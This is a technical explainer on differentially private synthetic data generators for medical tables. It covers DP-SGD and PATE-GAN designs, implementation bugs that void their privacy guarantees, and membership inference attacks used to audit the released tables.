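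DPGAN adds Gaussian noise to the critic's gradients, but it clips the critic's weights instead of clipping each gradient. Xie and colleagues argue that limiting the weights also limits the length of any gradient, and they scale the noise to that limit. The argument also requires limits on the input values and on the slopes of the network's activation functions.

The description of DP-CGANS shows how easily weight clipping and gradient clipping get mixed up. It says the program clips gradients to an interval set by a "parameter clip constant" of 0.01, the usual value for clipping weights. If that limit applies to each entry, a gradient with 100,000 entries can still have a length of up to about 3.2. The program has to scale the noise to that length and clip each patient's gradient separately.

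Later Wasserstein GANs, including CTGAN, replaced weight clipping with a gradient penalty. For each pair of a real and a synthetic row, the software picks a random point on the line between them, measures how fast the critic's score changes there, and penalises the critic if the rate differs from 1. If the point is halfway between a real man of 94 and a synthetic man of 40, its age is 67, and half of every value in that row comes from the real patient. The critic therefore receives information about real patients through the penalty. Clipping and adding noise only to the gradient of the real row's score does not prevent this.

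Zuo and colleagues close this gap by computing a separate loss for each patient. For every real row, they add the loss on that row, the loss on its synthetic partner and the penalty at the point between them, then clip the gradient of the sum. No other patient's data enters that sum, so clipping still bounds each patient's influence. *CTAB-GAN+* (2022), another private GAN for tables, instead adds no noise to the gradients from the synthetic rows or the penalty. The synthetic rows need no noise, but leaving it off the penalty is safe only if the points where the software computes it contain nothing from real patients.

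Nieminen and colleagues also use the gradient penalty to justify a clipping norm of C = 1. They reason that the penalty holds gradients close to length 1, so developers don't need to search for a good value. This works in their design because the software clips the gradient with respect to a synthetic row, which is the type of gradient the penalty controls. *CTAB-GAN+* uses C = 1 too, but it trains its discriminator with DP-SGD, which clips gradients with respect to the weights. The penalty does not hold those near 1. The privacy guarantee still holds there with C = 1, as it would with any other fixed value, but nothing shows that 1 is the best choice.

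Two other common features of GANs make it impossible to compute a separate gradient for each patient. The first is batch normalisation, which rescales each row by the average and spread of its batch, so every patient affects the gradients of the others. *Effective and Privacy preserving Tabular Data Synthesizing* (2021) notes that batch normalisation is no longer valid once the penalty treats each row separately. The generator can keep it because its batches are synthetic. The second feature is packing. The critics in CTGAN and DP-CGANS score ten rows at once, which helps them detect when the generator keeps producing the same patient. Each pack's gradient could be clipped instead, but a batch of 500 rows would then yield only 50 clipped gradients, and the noise in the worked example would grow from 0.63C to 6.3C.

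### Real data outside the gradient

DP-SGD protects only what passes through the noisy gradient, and CTGAN takes information from the real table in two other places.

CTGAN fits bell curves to each continuous column and stores each value as the curve it belongs to plus its position within that curve. The generator produces the same two items, and the software uses the curve's stored centre and width to turn them back into a number. In a small table, one patient with charges of $2 million may get a separate curve, whose centre then goes into the synthetic table without passing through the discriminator.

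Zuo and colleagues replace the curves with bins of equal width between the column's minimum and maximum, and assume that both limits are public. An age range of 0 to 120 would be public, but a maximum of 94 read from the table would not. Equal-width bins are also crude for skewed columns. With ten bins between zero and $2 million, every patient charged less than $200,000 falls into the first bin.

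CTGAN's choice of rows also breaks the privacy accountant's assumption that every patient enters training at the same rate, q. CTGAN uses a condition vector to set the category the generator should produce, such as a particular diagnosis, and then picks a real row with the same category for comparison. Because it oversamples rare categories, patients in those categories enter training more often. When CTGAN picks a column in which 10 of 1,000 patients have some diagnosis, each of the ten has about a 2.5% chance of supplying the row, instead of 0.1%. If that column is one of 20 and the others are balanced, these patients enter training a little more than twice as often as the average patient. Privacy loss per step grows with the square of the sampling rate, so they lose privacy nearly five times as fast as the accountant calculates.

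The private version reverses CTGAN's order by first drawing real patients, each independently with the same probability q. For each patient drawn, it picks a column at random and uses the patient's own value as the condition, and the generator makes a matching synthetic row. The condition then affects the discriminator only through that patient's clipped and noisy gradient. However, rare diagnoses are no longer oversampled as they were in CTGAN.

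This does not cover the generator's update, which also needs conditions because training penalises a generator that doesn't reproduce the requested category. If the program copied those conditions from real patients, the patients' values would reach the generator without noise. Drawing the conditions evenly from a public list of categories would avoid this. Zuo and colleagues do not specify where these conditions come from, so anyone using the design should check the code.

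*DP-CTGAN* (Fang, Dhami and Kersting, 2022) introduced the method of that name for medical tables. Zuo and colleagues reused the name for their 2026 version after finding that existing implementations kept parts of CTGAN that the privacy accounting did not cover. DP-CGANS keeps CTGAN's mixture of bell curves and extends the conditions from single columns to pairs, such as sex and diabetes. It samples each pair of values in proportion to the logarithm of its probability, so that rare combinations appear more often. Its stated privacy mechanism adds noise only to the discriminator's gradients, and a Rényi accountant stops training when the privacy budget runs out. The bell curves and the pair frequencies come from the real table without noise.

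### PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) needs no per-patient gradients. It adapts PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a method for training classifiers with the help of unlabelled public data, by using synthetic rows in place of the public data. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes the algorithm as follows.

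1. The software splits the patient table into k parts, with no patient in more than one part, and assigns a discriminator, called a teacher, to each.
2. Each teacher trains on its own part and on synthetic rows, without any noise.
3. The generator makes a new batch of synthetic rows, and every teacher classifies each row as real or fake. These classifications are the votes.
4. The software adds random noise to the two vote counts and labels the row with whichever noisy count is larger. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve.
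5. One more discriminator, the student, trains on the synthetic rows and their noisy labels. It never receives a real row.
6. The generator trains against the student.
7. The accountant adds the cost of the labels, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Each patient's record belongs to only one part and can influence only one teacher, so it can change each count by at most one vote, however unusual it is. The noise has to hide that vote. Everything after step 4 is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee extends to the student and the generator. It does not cover the teachers, which must stay secret.

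In PATE-GAN, the noise doesn't grow with the size of the network, but each label uses some of the privacy budget. Jordon and colleagues use one teacher per 1,000 patients, which makes 50 teachers for a table of 50,000. Suppose the noise has a scale of ten votes, with δ = 0.00001. Under the published formula, a budget of ε = 1 then allows only one label in the worst case. Each label uses less of the budget when the teachers agree, since one vote then hardly affects the outcome. But even if all 50 agree every time, the budget allows only 16 labels, and a batch in the original design needs 64.

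A developer who wants more labels at the same ε has to add more noise. Ganev and colleagues list λ = 0.001 as the default in two public programs, synthcity and smartnoise, which gives a noise scale of 1,000 votes. An ε of 1 then allows about 10,000 labels, or 160 batches. But with 50 teachers, the student receives the wrong label 49% of the time even when the teachers vote unanimously.

Small cohorts are a problem here too. At one teacher per 1,000 patients, a clinic with 1,000 patients has a single teacher, whose vote is the whole count. With ten teachers, each learns from only 100 patients, and noise large enough to hide one of the ten votes will often reverse the result.

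Because the privacy accounting gives a smaller ε when the teachers agree, the final ε itself reveals information about the patients. The original PATE adds noise to ε before publishing it, but PATE-GAN publishes the exact value, as Ganev and colleagues point out.

*Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (2023) describes another design, PATE-CTGAN, which combines the same voting with a separate conditional generator for each part of the table.

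### PATE-TabTransGAN

*PATE-TabTransGAN* (Youssef and Woźniak, 2026) keeps this cycle but changes the components. Its teachers are logistic regressions, simple classifiers that can learn from a small part of a table. Each teacher is refit every round on its own patients and an equal number of new synthetic rows. The student is a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It turns each column into a list of 64 numbers and processes the columns together through three layers, so it can learn, for instance, which drugs go with which diagnoses. Youssef and Woźniak argue that PATE-GAN's simpler student treats columns as nearly independent. The more complex student does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it still trains only on synthetic rows and noisy labels.

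They also replace the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise. The software counts the votes for "real", adds noise with standard deviation σ, and labels the row "real" if the result exceeds half the number of teachers. A Rényi accountant computes the privacy loss of each label from the margin of the vote and stops training once the total reaches the target ε.

The formula for each label's privacy loss is doubtful because it has the same form as PATE-GAN's, which assumes that one vote can change the probability of either label by at most a fixed factor. That is true of Laplace noise but not of Gaussian noise, where the factor increases as a label becomes less likely. Suppose 30 of 50 teachers vote "real" and σ = 5. The probability that the label comes out "fake" is 15.9%, and one more vote for "real" lowers it to 11.5%. The ratio is 1.38, whereas the formula assumes at most 1.08. At Rényi order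 10, a typical order for an ε between 2 and 4, a direct calculation gives a privacy loss of 0.14 for this label, and the formula gives 0.04. The computed ε can therefore be too low even if the program adds exactly the intended noise. The paper uses the worst-case loss only as a fallback. Using it for every label would be safe but would allow fewer labels within the same privacy budget.

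## Leaks that the privacy accounting misses

A privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from noisy gradients or noisy votes. But the program that trains the GAN usually also reads the patient table to scale the columns, list the categories, decide when to stop training, or help the developer choose between trained models. Information from these steps can reach the synthetic rows without noise, and the stated ε does not cover it.

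### How one patient stretches a column

Suppose 999 patients have hospital charges of up to $120,000 and one has charges of $2 million. Before training, the program divides every charge by the largest one in the column, so the generator produces numbers between 0 and 1. After training, the program multiplies the generator's numbers by that same largest charge. The multiplier is $2 million if the patient with the highest charges is in the table and $120,000 if not, even if the training is differentially private.

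Adding more noise to the training doesn't stop this leak and can make it easier to see. An untrained generator has ε = 0 under the privacy accounting. If its outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest charge among 1,000 synthetic rows will average about $1,998,000 with the patient in the table and about $119,900 without him. A well-trained generator would put most charges near the bottom of the range and might never produce one near the top.

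A diagnosis code that only one patient has leaks even if the generator is never trained. An untrained generator that picked evenly among 20 codes, including that one, would put it in about 50 of 1,000 rows.

A generator needs these ranges and category lists, called metadata, before it can start. Whether they leak private information depends on where the program gets them.

### The Texas and Adult experiments

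Stadler and colleagues ran their attack on the Texas hospital records and on Adult, a US census dataset often used for testing. The outliers in both had a rare category or a value beyond the column's 95% quantile. The attack reduces each synthetic table to a list of numbers, from which a classifier guesses whether the target was in the training data. The researchers tried three kinds of list: simple statistics for each column, counts of the values in each column, and correlations between pairs of columns.

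The first tests used CTGAN, IndHist and BayNet, none of which has differential privacy. IndHist counts the values in each column and draws every column separately, while BayNet also models how columns depend on one another. When CTGAN generated the rows, an attack using simple statistics had an advantage above 0.7 on three of the five outliers in the Texas data. Against IndHist, the attack did worse on the same three people, with an advantage as low as 0.23. In the Adult data, attacks using correlations worked best. Against IndHist, the highest advantage on any person there was 0.36 with simple statistics and above 0.68 with correlations, and the two figures were for different people. A hospital therefore can't tell in advance which of its patients a given generator will expose, even if it knows who the outliers are.

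Stadler and colleagues then tested two programs described as differentially private, PATE-GAN and PrivBayes. They ran PATE-GAN from its developers' own code and PrivBayes, a private version of BayNet that adds noise to its counts, from the public package DataSynthesizer. These are the programs that left two Texas outliers exposed at ε = 0.1. Both were written to read the metadata from the training table so that users wouldn't have to type it in.

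Stadler and colleagues supplied the metadata separately to repair the programs. For Texas, they took the categories from the dataset's public description and estimated the ranges from patients of a different year. Most of the outliers then had the protection guaranteed at ε = 0.1. A few still had less, and Stadler and colleagues suspect either further bugs or similarity between the two groups of patients. Adult has no such public description, so they took the ranges from the table itself and widened them to hide the outliers' exact values. The widened ranges still depend on who is in the table, so the Adult result is weaker evidence that the repair works.

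In another comparison on the Texas data, ε made little difference when PrivBayes took its metadata from the training table. The attack had an advantage of at least 0.65 against three of the five outliers at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1.

### Ranges from outside, and what they cost

The repair, which takes the ranges from other patients instead of the training table, can badly distort the synthetic table. The average accommodation charge in the Texas samples was between $9,000 and $11,000. Switching to other patients' ranges increased the error in the synthetic average from about $9,000 to $215,000 for BayNet, and from $34,000 to $621,000 for PrivBayes at ε = 10.

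Binning is probably the main cause. Suppose the outside range runs to $5 million and the program divides it into ten equal bins. Almost every patient falls into the first bin, and a program that draws charges evenly within that bin produces an average of about $250,000. A hospital can avoid much of this damage by setting a lower maximum, say $200,000, and recording every higher charge as $200,000. It must choose the maximum without looking at the patients' data. The table then no longer shows very expensive patients, which matters if the researchers want to study them.

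Another repair is to use differential privacy when estimating the range from the patients' data. One common method sorts the values into bins that double in width, such as $65,536 to $131,072 and $131,072 to $262,144. It adds noise to the number of patients in each bin and sets the ends of the range at the outermost bins whose noisy count is high enough. The patient with charges of $2 million is alone in his bin, so the noise hides him. If the range ends at $131,072, the program records his charge as $131,072. If the other 999 patients average $20,000, this lowers the overall average from $21,980 to about $20,100.

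Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, compared the three sources of metadata on a table of 4,898 wines, using PrivBayes and the statistical generator MST. The attack targeted a wine with values of 289 and 440 in two columns where no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5, respectively. When the generators took the ranges from the table, the attack was almost perfect in every case. When the ranges came from outside or from the noisy method, it did no better than guessing, with one exception. Even at ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, the noisy ranges still protected the wine.

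The attack's failure after the repair shows little more than that the metadata leak is closed, because the attack seems mainly to detect stretched ranges. Its features include each column's minimum and maximum, and it also failed, at every ε, against a wine that was unusual but lay within the range of the others.

Noisy ranges also use up privacy budget, and a table with many columns leaves little for each one. If a clinic sets aside ε = 0.5 for the ranges of 50 measurements, each gets 0.01, and the noise on every bin's count has a scale of 100 patients. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, this noise would often hide bins that hold dozens of people. Public limits, such as the measuring range of a blood pressure monitor, are better where they exist. For diagnosis codes, a hospital can use a published code list and merge everything else into "other". The full list protects rare codes but makes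 the critic larger, which lengthens the noise vector.

Researchers can test for a metadata leak without attack software by adding an invented patient with charges of $50 million and a diagnosis that doesn't exist, training at a very small ε, and searching the synthetic rows for either value. The search is worth running on the finished table as well as the generator's raw output, because a later processing step can reintroduce the real data's range. According to the documentation of synthcity, a widely used library of synthetic data generators, its PATE-GAN filters the generated rows to fit the training table's schema unless the user sets other constraints. Such a filter uses the real data again, so the post-processing guarantee no longer applies.

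### Repeated noise and a revealing stopping time

The 2024 audit by Annamalai and colleagues found the metadata leak in other programs too, along with some faults that are harder to spot. They audited two programs each for PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, a Wasserstein GAN with noisy gradients. One MST program and one DPWGAN program came from a 2018 NIST competition in which experts had reviewed the code. They trained 10,000 generators for each experiment. The first round used ordinary tables of 1,000 rows, at ε of 1 and 4, and the empirical epsilon was well above the claim in 16 of 24 experiments. Those 16 were all the experiments on the four programs from outside the competition, each of which read its metadata from the training table.

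In the next test, the tables had the same ranges and categories with or without the target. This closed the metadata leak, but synthcity's DPWGAN still failed on every table. The library had fixed the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers, so that users could reproduce their results. The program therefore added the same noise every time.

Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients over 80 with Gaussian noise added, and its program always starts from seed 0. Anyone can run the program to find the noise. If the noise is 0.42 and the clinic publishes 1.42, the true count is 1. Keeping the seed secret stops helping once the clinic publishes the count again with the same seed. If one patient joined in between, both numbers contain the same noise, so the difference between them shows whether that patient is over 80.

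Developers can check for repeated privacy noise by training twice on the same table and seeing whether the synthetic rows are identical. Drawing a fresh seed for the noise from the operating system each time prevents this, but the runs are then no longer exactly reproducible. Developers can still use a fixed seed when they test the code on invented patients. synthcity's documentation gives its PATE-GAN a default random state of 0, which doesn't prove that the privacy noise repeats but is a good reason to run the test. An example program for JAX, Google's machine-learning library, once reused its random numbers.

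Expert reviewers had missed the fault in the competition's DPWGAN program. The program trains until its accountant calculates that the privacy budget is spent, and for ε below 0.7 that calculation uses the exact number of patients. Adding one patient slightly lowers the sampling rate, so the budget lasts longer and the generator trains for more steps. An attacker can detect the difference in the synthetic rows. At claimed ε values of 0.1 and 0.4, Annamalai and colleagues got an ε_emp of 35.8 and 34.9, which means the attack was right almost every time. They found no violation at claimed values of 1 and 4, where the program uses a different accountant.

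These extreme figures came from a batch size of 1, and the audit's worst-case tables had only a handful of rows. The number of steps that a budget allows grows roughly with the square of the number of patients, so going from two patients to three more than doubles it. Going from 999 to 1,000 changes it by only 0.2%, which would be much harder to detect. The guarantee is void either way, because differential privacy has to hold for every table, but a hospital with thousands of patients faces a smaller practical risk than an ε_emp of 35 suggests.

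Attacks that saw the trained model had more information but missed this fault, because they looked only at the discriminator and the number of steps shows up mainly in the generator. Checking the code for any use of the exact patient count in the accountant, the stopping rule or the batch size is more reliable. The developer can repair the fault by setting the number of steps beforehand from a public or noisy count. If that count is too high, the sampling rate in the accounting is too low and the stated ε is too small, so the developer should round the count down and accept slightly fewer steps.

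A wrong noise scale leaves no visible symptom. An older version of DataSynthesizer had one that made the true ε about twice the stated value, and someone found it by reading the code. Annamalai and colleagues showed that an attack with access to the model can also find it, measuring ε at 2.03 and 3.92 for claimed values of 1 and 2. At a claimed 10, the true ε was too high to measure with their number of runs. A simpler check is to run the noise step thousands of times on one known count and compare the spread of the results with the spread expected from the formula. For Laplace noise, correcting this twofold error doubles the noise.

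*dpmm* (2025), which introduces a library of private statistical generators, describes fixed random states and data-dependent ranges as problems in many existing packages. It also mentions floating-point vulnerabilities, which arise because a computer can store only certain fractions, so the last digits of a noisy number can reveal something about the original number. The usual fix is a library that draws its noise on a fixed grid, which is somewhat slower.

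### Six programs for PATE-GAN

In a reproduction study, Ganev and colleagues compared six public versions of PATE-GAN and found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. Three of the versions come from members of the group that invented the method: the original code of 2019, an update of 2021 and the version in synthcity. The other three come from the Alan Turing Institute, Borealis AI and SmartNoise, a library for differential privacy. Synthcity and SmartNoise are each downloaded more than 4,500 times a month. The table lists the violations by kind, with a way to look for each.

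| Fault | Programs | Check | Repair and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator trains on all patients, with no teachers and no accountant | original, Turing | Look for separate teachers in the code | Rewrite the program; expect lower scores |
| Teachers share patients | original, updated, synthcity, Turing | Log which rows each teacher receives; no row should reach two | Split the table once, before training; each teacher learns from fewer patients |
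| The accountant's formula is wrong | synthcity, Borealis, SmartNoise | Recompute ε from the same votes with another program | synthcity has to stop sooner; the other two can train longer |
| Ranges come from the patients | original, updated, synthcity, Borealis | Add an invented outlier | Public limits; coarser columns |
| The noise has the wrong shape or scale | original, updated, Turing | Label one fixed vote thousands of times and measure the spread | More wrong labels |
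| δ enters the noise formula wrongly | original, Turing | Work out the noise by hand | More noise |
| Generation uses the exact label counts | original | See what the generator receives besides random numbers | Add noise to the counts; a small error in large groups |

Some of these leaks come from a one-character mistake in the code. The original program uses ^ for powers, but in Python 10^5 is 15, while 10\*\*5 is 100,000. A program that calculates 1/δ this way, with δ = 0.00001, adds only half the noise that the usual Gaussian formula requires. In the 2021 update, the noise has scale λ instead of 1/λ. This bug has no effect at the default of λ = 1, but Ganev and colleagues lowered λ to 0.001 to make the privacy budget last. The accounting was then based on noise with a scale of 1,000 votes, while the program added noise with a scale of 0.001 votes.

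The update also has an indexing bug that gives every teacher the last teacher's patients. With ten teachers, nine-tenths of the patients are never used, so the votes can't leak their data. Each remaining patient can affect all ten votes instead of one. In synthcity, the teachers draw new samples from the whole table in every round, so each teacher eventually trains on every patient.

To see whether the faults matter in practice, Ganev and colleagues set ε to 1 and attacked all six programs with access only to the synthetic rows. One test used an artificial table of four identical rows and a target unlike them. The other used a table of 858 women screened for cervical cancer, with a real patient as the target. In both tests, ε_emp was far above 1 for every program, and the setup could measure at most about 4.7. The second test is more worrying for a hospital because it worked on a real table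 without access to the model.

The result for SmartNoise is puzzling because its one listed violation makes the accountant overestimate ε about sixfold, which ends training early but should make the release safer. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the method itself may be at fault. PATE-GAN's privacy analysis uses formulas from the original PATE but gives the noise parameter the opposite meaning and omits a condition that one of the formulas needs. They leave the question open, and until it is settled, correcting every fault in the table is not enough to trust a PATE-GAN program's ε.

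### Usefulness that came from a leak

Ganev and colleagues also tried to reproduce PATE-GAN's usefulness. Like the original paper, they trained 12 kinds of classifier on the synthetic rows and scored them on real held-out records. At ε = 1, they report scores that average 25% to 77% below the published ones, depending on the implementation.

The percentages behind these averages match the published scores only if losses are divided by the original paper's score above chance and gains by its whole score, which makes the gains smaller. The original program scored 0.83 on a dataset of spoken letters, against 0.64 in the paper. If gains and losses were calculated the same way, that one result would change the program's average from a 25% shortfall to a gain of about 3%. The averages for the other five programs would barely change.

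On the credit card fraud dataset, the paper's main example, the published AUC was 0.87. Three of the programs, including the original, scored exactly 0.50, which is no better than guessing. synthcity scored 0.52, Borealis 0.63 and SmartNoise 0.74. Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions are fraudulent, so if a generator misses them, the classifiers have no examples of fraud to learn from.

The original program takes the number of rows to generate for each label as input, and its developers used the exact counts from the training data. Ganev and colleagues had left these counts out because they are unprotected information about the real records. When the researchers restored the counts, the fraud score rose from 0.50 to 0.876, and by their measure the average shortfall over the four datasets fell from 24.6% to 3.3%. The published scores can therefore be reproduced, but with a program that uses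 exact counts and has no teachers and no accountant, so they are not evidence of what PATE-GAN can do at ε = 1.

Protecting the exact counts would have taken little of the privacy budget. With ε = 0.1 set aside for them, Laplace noise would change a count by about 10 on average. That is 2% of the fraud cases, which would hardly affect the classifiers. The cervical cancer table has only 55 positive biopsies, so the error there would be about 18%. A clinic that wants the right share of a rare diagnosis in its synthetic table has to use a larger ε for that count or accept the error.

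### Tuning on the patients

Ganev and colleagues also followed the original evaluation by training five generators for each setting, drawing five tables from each, and keeping the best of the 25 scores for every classifier. This inflates the programs' scores. Borealis's version scored 0.943 on cervical cancer at ε = 1, slightly above the 0.940 that classifiers reached with the real training data. The held-out fifth of the table has only about 11 women with a positive biopsy, so the best of 25 scores is bound to be partly luck.

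Choosing the best of several training runs can leak information about patients. Suppose a developer trains one generator with a clipping norm of 0.1 and another with 1, then keeps the one whose synthetic data has an average charge closer to the real average. A single patient with charges of $2 million can change which generator is kept, and so which table the hospital releases. The privacy accounting misses this leak if it covers only the winning run.

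This fault cannot be detected from the synthetic rows. Checking for it requires the training log and a count of every model the developer trained on the patients' data, including failed attempts. The safe repair is to include all of them in the privacy accounting. Twenty runs with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 each add up to ε of about 5.5 at δ = 0.00001, because the Gaussian privacy parameter μ grows with the square root of the number of runs. Bringing the total back to 1 takes roughly 4.5 times as much noise in every run. Comparing the results with real patients adds further privacy loss, unless the developer adds noise to those scores as well.

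Tuning on another table, such as a public one with similar columns or a synthetic one from an earlier private release, uses much less of the privacy budget. But the best settings for that table may not suit the private one. A developer can also take the settings from published work and train once.

### Shuffled batches

The ε from a DP-SGD accountant depends on drawing the batches at random. Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan (2020) worked out the accounting for algorithms that draw a random subsample of the records before each noisy step, in *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant*. When batches are shuffled instead, each patient is in exactly one batch per pass, and an attacker can rely on this.

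In the earlier example, a hospital with 50,000 patients trains for 2,000 steps with batches of 500 and a noise multiplier of 1. With independent sampling, ε is 3.3. With shuffling, the same run makes 20 passes through the data, and every patient contributes 20 times. A calculation that ignores the random order gives μ = √20, or about 4.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 28. The true ε for shuffled training may be well below 28, but it is not guaranteed to be as low as 3.3.

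A developer can check whether the program shuffles or samples independently by following one patient through training. With shuffling, the patient appears exactly once in each pass of 100 batches. With independent sampling, the patient is missing from about 37% of such stretches and appears two or three times in some others. Switching to independent sampling reduces quality only slightly, but batch sizes then vary, here mostly between 450 and 550, and some training code can't handle that. A developer who must keep shuffling can instead raise the noise multiplier to about 5.7, which brings the cautious calculation back to ε = 3.3 but makes the noise nearly six times as large.

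### Which of the reported bugs have been repaired

Annamalai and colleagues reported their findings to the developers in February 2024, but only two had replied by May. One was Hazy, a synthetic data company, whose PrivBayes program still learns metadata from users' tables but now warns them when it does. The other was synthcity, whose version 0.2.10 still had both the metadata fault and the repeated seed. The other three faulty programs hadn't changed. DataSynthesizer still leaked metadata two years after Stadler and colleagues described the problem.

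In June 2024, Ganev and colleagues wrote to the developers of the six PATE-GAN programs, identifying the faulty lines of code and suggesting fixes. When they checked again in February 2025, nobody had fixed any of the bugs. Version 0.2.12 of synthcity came out on 8 May 2025, according to piwheels, but it is unclear whether it fixed any of them. In June 2026, synthcity's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, still listed PATE-GAN and DP-GAN among its "Privacy-focused" models.

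## Choosing attacks that could detect a leak

A hospital cannot assume that developers have fixed their programs, so it should test its own synthetic data with attacks strong enough to find a leak before releasing it. Most attacks compute a score for the target record, and the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if the score is above a threshold. In the table, x is the target record, S is the published synthetic table, and R is a reference table of records from other real people in the same population.

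| Attack | Score for x (higher means "in") | What the attacker needs besides x |
|---|---|---|
| Closest row | Minus the distance from x to the nearest row of S | S |
| GAN-Leaks, calibrated | Distance from x to the nearest row of a second GAN's output, minus the distance to the nearest row of S | S, and R to train the second GAN |
| Monte Carlo | Share of the rows of S within a fixed radius of x | S |
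| DOMIAS | Density of S around x, divided by the density of R around x | S and R |
| LOGAN, white-box | The trained discriminator's score for x | The discriminator |
| LOGAN, black-box | The score for x from a discriminator that the attacker trains | S, and in later versions R |
| GroundHog | A classifier's probability of "in", from summary statistics of S | S, R and the generator's training program |
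| Querybased | A classifier's probability of "in", from counts of rows in S that match x on a few columns | S, R and the generator's training program |

### Looking for rows near the target

The closest-row attack assumes that a generator will produce a near-copy of a patient record it has memorised. The attacker converts every row to numbers, with a 0 or 1 for each category, measures the distance from the target to each synthetic row, and keeps the smallest distance.

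This score depends heavily on how unusual the patient is. A healthy man of 40 with no diagnoses is close to some synthetic row whether or not the hospital used his record, while a patient with 60 diagnosis codes is far from every row. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a second GAN on other people's records and subtracting the patient's distance to the nearest published row from the distance to the second GAN's nearest row. Suppose the man's distance is 1 for both GANs, and the other patient's is 12 for the second GAN and 9 for the published one. Their calibrated scores are 0 and 3, so the patient with 60 codes now looks more like a member. Calibration improved the attack at every training set size on MIMIC-III, a table of intensive-care patients.

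An attacker with more access can do better. If he can choose the generator's latent codes, he can search for the code whose output is closest to the target instead of relying on the rows the hospital published. With the generator's weights, he can use gradients to guide that search. Chen and colleagues found that, on a dataset of face images, access to the weights raised the AUC by at least 0.03 over access to generated samples alone.

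A calibration that needs less computation replaces the second GAN with the nearest real record in the reference table. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software library with 13 attacks, includes this calibration, but the printed formula subtracts both distances. This must be a mistake, because the calibration works only if the distance to the reference record is added.

The Monte Carlo attack counts the synthetic rows within a chosen radius of the target record, because an overfitted generator may produce several rows close to a training record. The result depends on the radius, and if it is too small, almost every patient has a count of zero. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* (Fantino, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) sets the radius to the median distance between a real record and its nearest synthetic row.

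DOMIAS also uses the area around the target, but it compares the density of synthetic rows there with the density of reference rows, which represent the population. If the area contains 3% of the synthetic rows and 1% of the reference rows, the ratio is 3. If it contains 3% of both, the ratio is 1, and the target is probably just a common type of patient. The attacker usually estimates each density by placing a small bell curve on every row and adding up the curves' heights at the target. This works poorly in tables with many columns, where nearly every patient is far from every other.

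In a white-box LOGAN attack, the attacker feeds the target record to the GAN's own discriminator, which tends to score records higher if it trained on them. An attacker without access to that discriminator can train another GAN on the synthetic rows and use its discriminator instead. A later version trains a discriminator to tell synthetic rows from reference rows and guesses that a record was in the training data if it looks synthetic, which makes it similar to DOMIAS. Some challenge organisers also use the name for a calibrated distance attack with no discriminator, so readers need to check the code to know which attack produced a "LOGAN" result.

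### Learning what the target changes

A shadow model is a generator that the attacker trains. Hafner and Sun (2024) describe the procedure in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*.

1. The attacker takes a sample of real records from the population, without the target.
2. He flips a coin to decide whether to add the target.
3. He trains a generator on the result, with the hospital's program and settings, and draws a synthetic table.
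4. He repeats this many times, which gives him a collection of synthetic tables labelled "in" or "out".
5. He reduces each table to a list of numbers and trains a classifier to predict the label.
6. He reduces the hospital's table in the same way and gives it to the classifier.

GroundHog, the attack that Stadler and colleagues used on the Texas records, summarises the table's columns in the same way for every target. Querybased instead counts the synthetic rows that match the target's values in particular sets of columns.

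Here is an example of what such a count can detect. A hospital's table has 40 yes-or-no columns, and the distance between two patients is the number of columns in which they differ. The target is the only patient with tuberculosis, a kidney transplant and a lithium prescription. The attacker trains the generator with and without his record and draws 1,000 synthetic rows each time.

| | Trained without the target | Trained with the target |
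|---|---|---|
| Columns in which the closest row differs from him | 6 | 6 |
| Synthetic rows with all three codes | 2 | 9 |

In both tables, the row closest to the target has no lithium prescription and differs from him in five other columns. The rows with all three codes differ from him in at least eight of the other 37 columns, so none of them is the closest. The closest-row attack therefore gives him a score of −6 whether or not he was included, and the score can't reveal which. If the number of rows with all three codes varies by chance around an average of 2 without him and 9 with him, an attacker who guesses "in" at five or more is right about 94% of the time when he was included and wrong about 5% of the time when he wasn't.

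Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, found a similar pattern in real data. They simulated an attacker who guesses that a target was in the training data when a synthetic row matches the target exactly on chosen columns. In each of ten health datasets, they tried all 1,048,575 possible subsets of 20 columns. On average the attack got worse as it used more columns, and even with the best subset of each size, it did much worse when it had to match all 20. Comparing whole records is therefore not a worst-case test, although researchers often defend it as one.

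In their 24 experiments on ordinary tables, Annamalai and colleagues detected 16 violations of the claimed ε with the Querybased attack and only 7 with the closest-row attack. In the nine cases that only Querybased caught, its AUC was at least 0.95, while the closest-row attack's was about 0.5. For one PrivBayes program, they plotted the scores and found that the distance to the closest row was about the same with and without the target.

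The comparison favours Querybased because its attacker knew every other record in the table and had thousands of shadow models, and because the leaks were metadata leaks, which counts and ranges expose especially well. But more knowledge would not have made the closest-row attack work, because its score hardly changed when the target was added. Querybased also found almost nothing in three of the six programs, even on tables designed to make them leak.

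Ward and colleagues leave shadow models out of their library. They argue that an outsider rarely knows which generator a hospital used, that the hospital can keep this secret, and that training so many models takes too much computation. Hafner and Sun also find it hard to justify assuming that the attacker knows the program behind a published table. Both objections are reasonable when estimating what a stranger could learn. But a hospital looking for faults in its own release already has the program, and ignoring it needlessly weakens the test.

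### The case for cheap distance checks

The best argument for distance attacks is speed. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, the closest-row attack took 0.14 seconds on average and required no model training. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that publishes weekly synthetic versions of a table with billions of records. Training many extra generators before each release would be impractical. Distance attacks also detect generators that copy their training rows, which is the crudest failure. They can also be strong. When Fantino and colleagues compared a distance attack with Monte Carlo, DOMIAS and a density attack without reference data, it was usually the strongest of the four.

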